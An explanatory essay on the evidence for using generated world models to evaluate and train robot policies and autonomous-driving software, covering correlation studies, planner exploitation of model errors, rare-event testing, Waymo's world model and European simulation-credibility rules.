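Some of the best evidence for trusting world models comes from *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026). The team trained small video models on about 600 episodes of robot play per task, which one person can record in around six hours. They then compared finished and partly trained versions of four kinds of policy on four tasks: pushing a T-shaped block to a target, threading a rope through clips, putting a mug on a plate and sweeping a pile into a tray. They started each version from the same 20 arrangements of objects in the model and on a real two-armed robot.

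The correlations for the four tasks were 0.85, 0.86, 0.89 and 0.99. Scores in the model tended to be slightly too high, except for the T-shaped block. The researchers summarise the agreement with correlations instead of an average error, so the study is better evidence for choosing between policies than for quoting a success rate. All 20 arrangements also came from the range the model had seen in training.

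Google DeepMind ran a larger comparison with a version of its video generator Veo 2 that takes robot movements as input and generates four camera views. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports more than 1,600 real trials of eight policy versions on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The main comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People judged whether each eight-second rollout succeeded. The model ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates showed a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, whereas those in the Interactive World Simulator were mostly too high, so a buyer can't apply the same correction to every world model.

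The researchers also changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, soft toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up. For the strongest policy, the model correctly predicted that an unfamiliar object would lower the success rate most and soft toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although the comparison covers only a handful of conditions.

Finding hazards requires less accuracy than estimating how often they occur. In one generated scene, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand with its gripper. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. The researchers reproduced both kinds of unsafe behaviour with real props. A generated hazard is a useful suggestion for a real test, even if the model gets its frequency wrong. Failing to find a hazard is much weaker evidence, because the model may be unable to generate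 the relevant accident.

*RoboWorld* reports an even closer match. Its researchers ran eight policies in a world model from the starting frames of a real-world robot benchmark, producing 4,186 rollouts of 30 seconds each. GPT-4o scored progress on a scale from 0 to 5, and the scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard. The evaluation took about 100 hours on one data-centre graphics card. This is very good evidence that the world model can rank policies, but the scores measure progress rather than how often each policy succeeds.

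*RoboWorld* also edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft and a mine tunnel. The results still had a correlation of 0.970 with the same leaderboard, which came from ordinary surroundings. This shows that the edited backgrounds hardly changed the ranking in the model. Nobody ran the robots in a spacecraft, so we don't know whether the real ranking would stay the same there.

Other models do much worse. *ProWorld* (2026) compared three of them on 12 combinations of policy and task, and found correlations of 0.95, 0.67 and 0.33 with real success rates. The best of the three still showed the success bias common in robot models. On the line that best fits its results, a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed 26%. Adding footage of failures to the training data lowered this to 19%.

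A small average bias doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. After the extra training in *DreamTrue*, the average bias was only 0.4 percentage points, but the typical error was still 7.1 points.

### Whether better pictures lead to better decisions

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests world models by how much they help an agent. The agent proposes several plans, and the world model generates a video of each. The agent then chooses the most promising plan, carries it out, looks at the result and starts again. The score depends on whether the agent completes its task, not on video quality. The tasks took place in conventional simulators, so the results don't establish success in the real world.

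The table shows success rates in per cent for an agent based on a vision-language model. SVD is a video generator with 1.5 billion parameters, and this version of Wan 2.1 has 14 billion. "Action training" means further training on examples of actions and what the agent saw after each one.

| World model | Recognising a partly hidden object | Finding the place in a photograph | Handling objects with a robot arm |
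|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 35.4 | 44.5 |
| SVD | 57.7 | 40.3 | 44.0 |
| SVD with action training | 61.0 | 43.1 | 46.5 |
| Wan 2.1 | 58.3 | 38.2 | 44.0 |
| Wan 2.1 with action training | 62.6 | 45.1 | not reported |

After action training, SVD helped the agent more than the much larger Wan 2.1 did without it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that visual quality alone doesn't guarantee success and that following actions accurately matters more. However, the best result for recognising objects, 64.8%, came from Runway's Gen-4, which took text prompts and had no action training. Generated views can help an agent identify an object even if they are less useful for predicting the exact effect of a movement.

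The robot-arm results are disappointing. With SVD, the agent's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.5%, which is only four more successes in 200 episodes and could easily be chance. A weaker starting policy improved much more, from 24.0% to 44.7%, so a world model may help most when the agent's proposals are poor.

*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best counterargument to the claim that picture quality matters little. The researchers compared world models from a public competition with real robot trials and found that measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with how well the generated results matched reality. This makes sense, because a robot policy can't respond properly to a generated video in which the cup has melted into the table. But some of the correlation came from the researchers' rating of the results, which also rewarded visual quality.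 A rollout with the right outcome scored 3 if it looked good and 2 if it didn't.

Background stability was an unhelpful visual measure in that study. Models that scored higher on it tended to match reality less well, with a correlation of −0.45. A completely still video gets an excellent stability score even though it shows none of the commanded actions. *WorldArena* (2026) similarly found that Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual scores but only limited advantages on measures related to robot tasks.

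### How a planner finds the model's errors

Zhang and colleagues found that generating more possible futures helped an agent recognise objects. Its success rate rose from 53.4% to 61.0% when it used SVD about 11 times per episode instead of three. A much larger search can lower success, because the planner selects the plans with the highest predicted success, including those the model has overestimated.

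Suppose one action sequence in 1,000 triggers a glitch in the model that makes a cup jump into the gripper. The model predicts a 100% chance of success for that sequence, but the sequence always fails on the real robot. The planner can also choose ordinary plans that succeed 90% of the time in the model and 80% of the time in reality. If the planner finds a glitch sequence, it will choose that sequence over the ordinary plans because its predicted success rate is higher.

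| Action sequences tried | Chance of finding a glitch | Real success rate of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 29% |
| 9,000 | more than 99.9% | almost 0% |

The model has no glitches on 99.9% of action sequences, but a thorough planner will almost always choose one that fails. Testing the model on a random sample of sequences would probably miss the problem.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect in world models that predict abstract features instead of video. A standard planner tried 300 action sequences, kept the 30 whose predicted results were closest to the goal, and tried 300 more like them, for 30 rounds. The researchers ran the current plan in the real simulator after every round. In a task of moving through a door to another room, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to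 28% when the search was extended to 60, even though the predicted results kept getting closer to the goal.

In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the share was 8% or less, so a long search isn't always harmful. In the door task, the predicted result was barely better than guessing at telling good plans from bad ones, with an AUROC of 0.51 versus 0.5.

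As a remedy, Tian and colleagues use a small inverse-dynamics network to infer the movements from the predicted states. If these differ from the planned movements, the planner ranks the plan lower. In the door task, this raised final success from 39% to 76%. Many of the bad plans had exploited mismatches between recorded positions and pictures in the training data, so planning with the model exposed an error that could be fixed. A model trained further on corrected positions reached 82%.

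Letting the planner see the real scene again during the task also helps, but not always much. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that saw only the first real frame succeeded in 23% of episodes. Letting it see the result of every step and replan raised this to 30%. Each new observation corrected the planner's estimate of where things were, but the planner still had to choose its next action using short, imperfect predictions.

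Another approach is to check whether the data support a decision before acting on it. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measure regret, the difference between the value of the best available action and that of the chosen one. Their test compares the predicted advantage of the planner's choice with two sources of doubt:

margin = predicted advantage over a fixed action − model error × coverage gap

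The researchers measure the model error on real clips that they set aside. The coverage gap is large when the planner favours actions that are rare in the training footage. In a simulated pushing task, the average regret was 0.06 for decisions that passed the test and 0.38 for those that failed. Video quality scores didn't identify the good decisions.

The method can also estimate how much footage is missing. With 10,000 clips, ten possible actions and a cap of 20 on the weight of any clip, each action needs about 50 clips in comparable scenes. But the test assumes that no hidden factor influences both the recorded action and the outcome. The ice in the icy-road example is such a factor, so hard braking could pass the test there.

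Training a policy inside a world model also searches for high scores, so it can exploit the same kinds of error. The Interactive World Simulator gives encouraging evidence for a milder kind of training, in which people steered the simulated robot and policies learned to imitate them. With 100 of these demonstrations per task, one kind of policy averaged a real-world task score of 87.9%, compared with 90.3% for the same number of real demonstrations. A second kind scored 76.2% with simulated demonstrations and 73.6% with real ones, but a third scored only 73.1% with simulated demonstrations, compared with 88.8% with real ones.

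The result doesn't show that a policy could safely learn by trial and error in the same model, because a person demonstrating how to pick up a mug has no reason to try thousands of strange movements in search of a glitch. Dreamer 4's success in the real Minecraft shows that trial-and-error training inside a world model can work. In each case, the policy's performance outside the model is the convincing test.

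### New policies, rare events and longer rollouts

A world model that has ranked eight policies correctly may still misjudge a ninth. Suppose the first eight all lift a cup by its handle, and the new one pushes it along the table. The correct rankings of the first eight are little evidence that the model predicts sliding well. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that visits new states or exploits an error.

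World models sometimes rank policies in the wrong order. In *Compression Forcing* (2026), one world model predicted a higher success rate for an early version of a robot policy than for the finished one. Some of the models in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reversed the real order of two well-known policies, Octo and OpenVLA.

Errors can also be largest for the best policies, which matter most. *PrimeSim* (2026) tested eight policies whose success rates in a conventional simulator ranged from 29% to 85%. Its own model ranked them in the same order as the simulator, with an average error of 2.8 points. A comparison model underestimated the three best by 12 to 18 points, which would be a serious problem for a company deciding whether its latest version is an improvement.

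There is also evidence that agreement can extend to new policies. *PlayWorld* (2026) describes a model trained on the behaviour of a single policy that played with objects by itself. The model's predicted success rates for a varied set of other policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates, measured over 20 real trials per policy.

The best way to find out is to hold some policies back. The tester should freeze the world model, the judge and any correction formula, and record the predictions before running the held-back policies in the real world. These policies should include a kind not used to develop the model, because a slightly later version of a familiar policy is too easy a test. They should also include one trained or selected inside the world model, since that one is the most likely to depend on the model's errors.

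A few real trials can also correct a prediction, but only if the model's predictions are right in individual cases. Suppose a new policy succeeds in 85% of 1,000 generated rollouts. The tester then runs the policy from 50 other starting scenes, both in the model and in reality, and it succeeds in 42 of the model runs and 30 of the real ones. The model's success rate is therefore 24 percentage points too high in these scenes, and subtracting this from 85% gives a corrected estimate of 61%.

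If the model showed a false success in 13 of the 50 scenes and a false failure in one, the 95% interval around this estimate is plus or minus about 13 points. The 50 real trials alone would give 60%, plus or minus 14 points, so the thousand rollouts add almost no precision. They would be much more useful if the model's successes and failures usually matched the real ones scene by scene.

Rare events need separate tests. The policies in the *PrimeSim* comparison failed between 15% and 71% of the time, so good agreement there is very weak evidence about a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts. Waiting for such a failure on a real robot would take too long, but a tester can often stage the situation that leads to it. For example, the tester could move the cup just as the gripper closes, 100 times with the real robot and 100 times in the model.

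A longer rollout is more likely to contain an error that changes the outcome. If the chance of such an error is 1% in each second, about 8% of eight-second rollouts will contain one, compared with 45% of one-minute rollouts. Ma, Wang and colleagues found that several general video generators started plausibly but lost track of objects or the camera's position within 40 seconds. A company whose robot needs a minute to finish a task should therefore test rollouts of at least a minute.

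The policy also has to choose its actions from the generated frames during these tests. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the model with a correlation of 0.983 received each policy's recorded actions instead. This is a fair test of whether the model predicts the results of given actions, but it leaves out how the policy reacts to the model's errors. If the model draws a cup two centimetres too far left, a policy acting on that frame moves differently, which changes the next frame.

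### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, introduced the Waymo World Model in February 2026. It adapts Genie 3 to driving and generates both camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, and can use text to change things such as the weather. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulated scene.

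Waymo says the controls let engineers ask whether its car could have driven more confidently in a situation where it gave way. This is a counterfactual question. The launch announcement supports its claims of realism with videos, but it gives no correlation between simulated and real outcomes, no error in predicted collision rates and no results for driving software that the developers had held back.

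Another Waymo validation study, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021), recreated 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the people involved with Waymo's system. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The study used an earlier simulator, so it isn't evidence about the new world model. Waymo also publishes crash statistics for its robotaxis, but these are much better evidence about the safety of the cars than about the accuracy of a simulator, because Waymo relies on track tests and ordinary road driving as well as simulation.

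Even an excellent world model would answer only part of the question about rare crashes:

crashes per mile = dangerous events per mile × chance of a crash in each event

The model can help estimate the chance of a crash once a pedestrian has stepped into the road, but how often pedestrians do so has to be measured in real traffic. If an event occurs once in a million miles and the simulated car crashes in 2% of cases, the predicted rate is one crash in 50 million miles. If the real car would crash in 10% of cases, the true rate is one in 10 million. Waymo could check the 2% by staging similar events on a closed track, at least for events that are easier to stage than a tornado.

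Some developers use the video model for only part of the simulation. The survey on video models describes OmniDreams, a driving system that generates what the car's sensors would record. A separate simulator controls the traffic and the physics, so a mistake in the picture can't directly change how far the car slides.

### What regulators ask of simulation

European rules already require more than a realistic appearance. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to submit simulation results but requires them to show that the simulation is credible. The assessment covers five properties:

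- **Capability:** what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real data.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the vehicle and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive.

The United Nations guidelines on assessing automated driving use the same five properties. Manufacturers have to define suitable measures and justify the accuracy they need for each use. Neither text sets a single correlation that every simulator must reach.

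Manufacturers also have to document the simulation's assumptions, known limits and uncertainty, and compare its results with physical tests. The validation data must cover the functions the simulation is meant to represent. A good match on dry streets in daylight would therefore not justify using a world model as evidence about snow. If a simulation involves chance, the manufacturer must be able to repeat a run exactly, which for a video model means recording the seed and all the inputs.

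Some of these requirements are harder to meet with a video model than with a physics engine. Sensitivity tests, for example, are less direct because a video model has no friction setting to vary. Training footage from many sources also makes it harder to document where the model's behaviour comes from.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, so a federal agency doesn't normally approve the simulator before a car goes on sale. A buyer or insurer can still ask for the same evidence a European regulator would, including the version of the world model that produced it. If the developer has retrained the model since then, someone has to repeat the comparison with physical tests.
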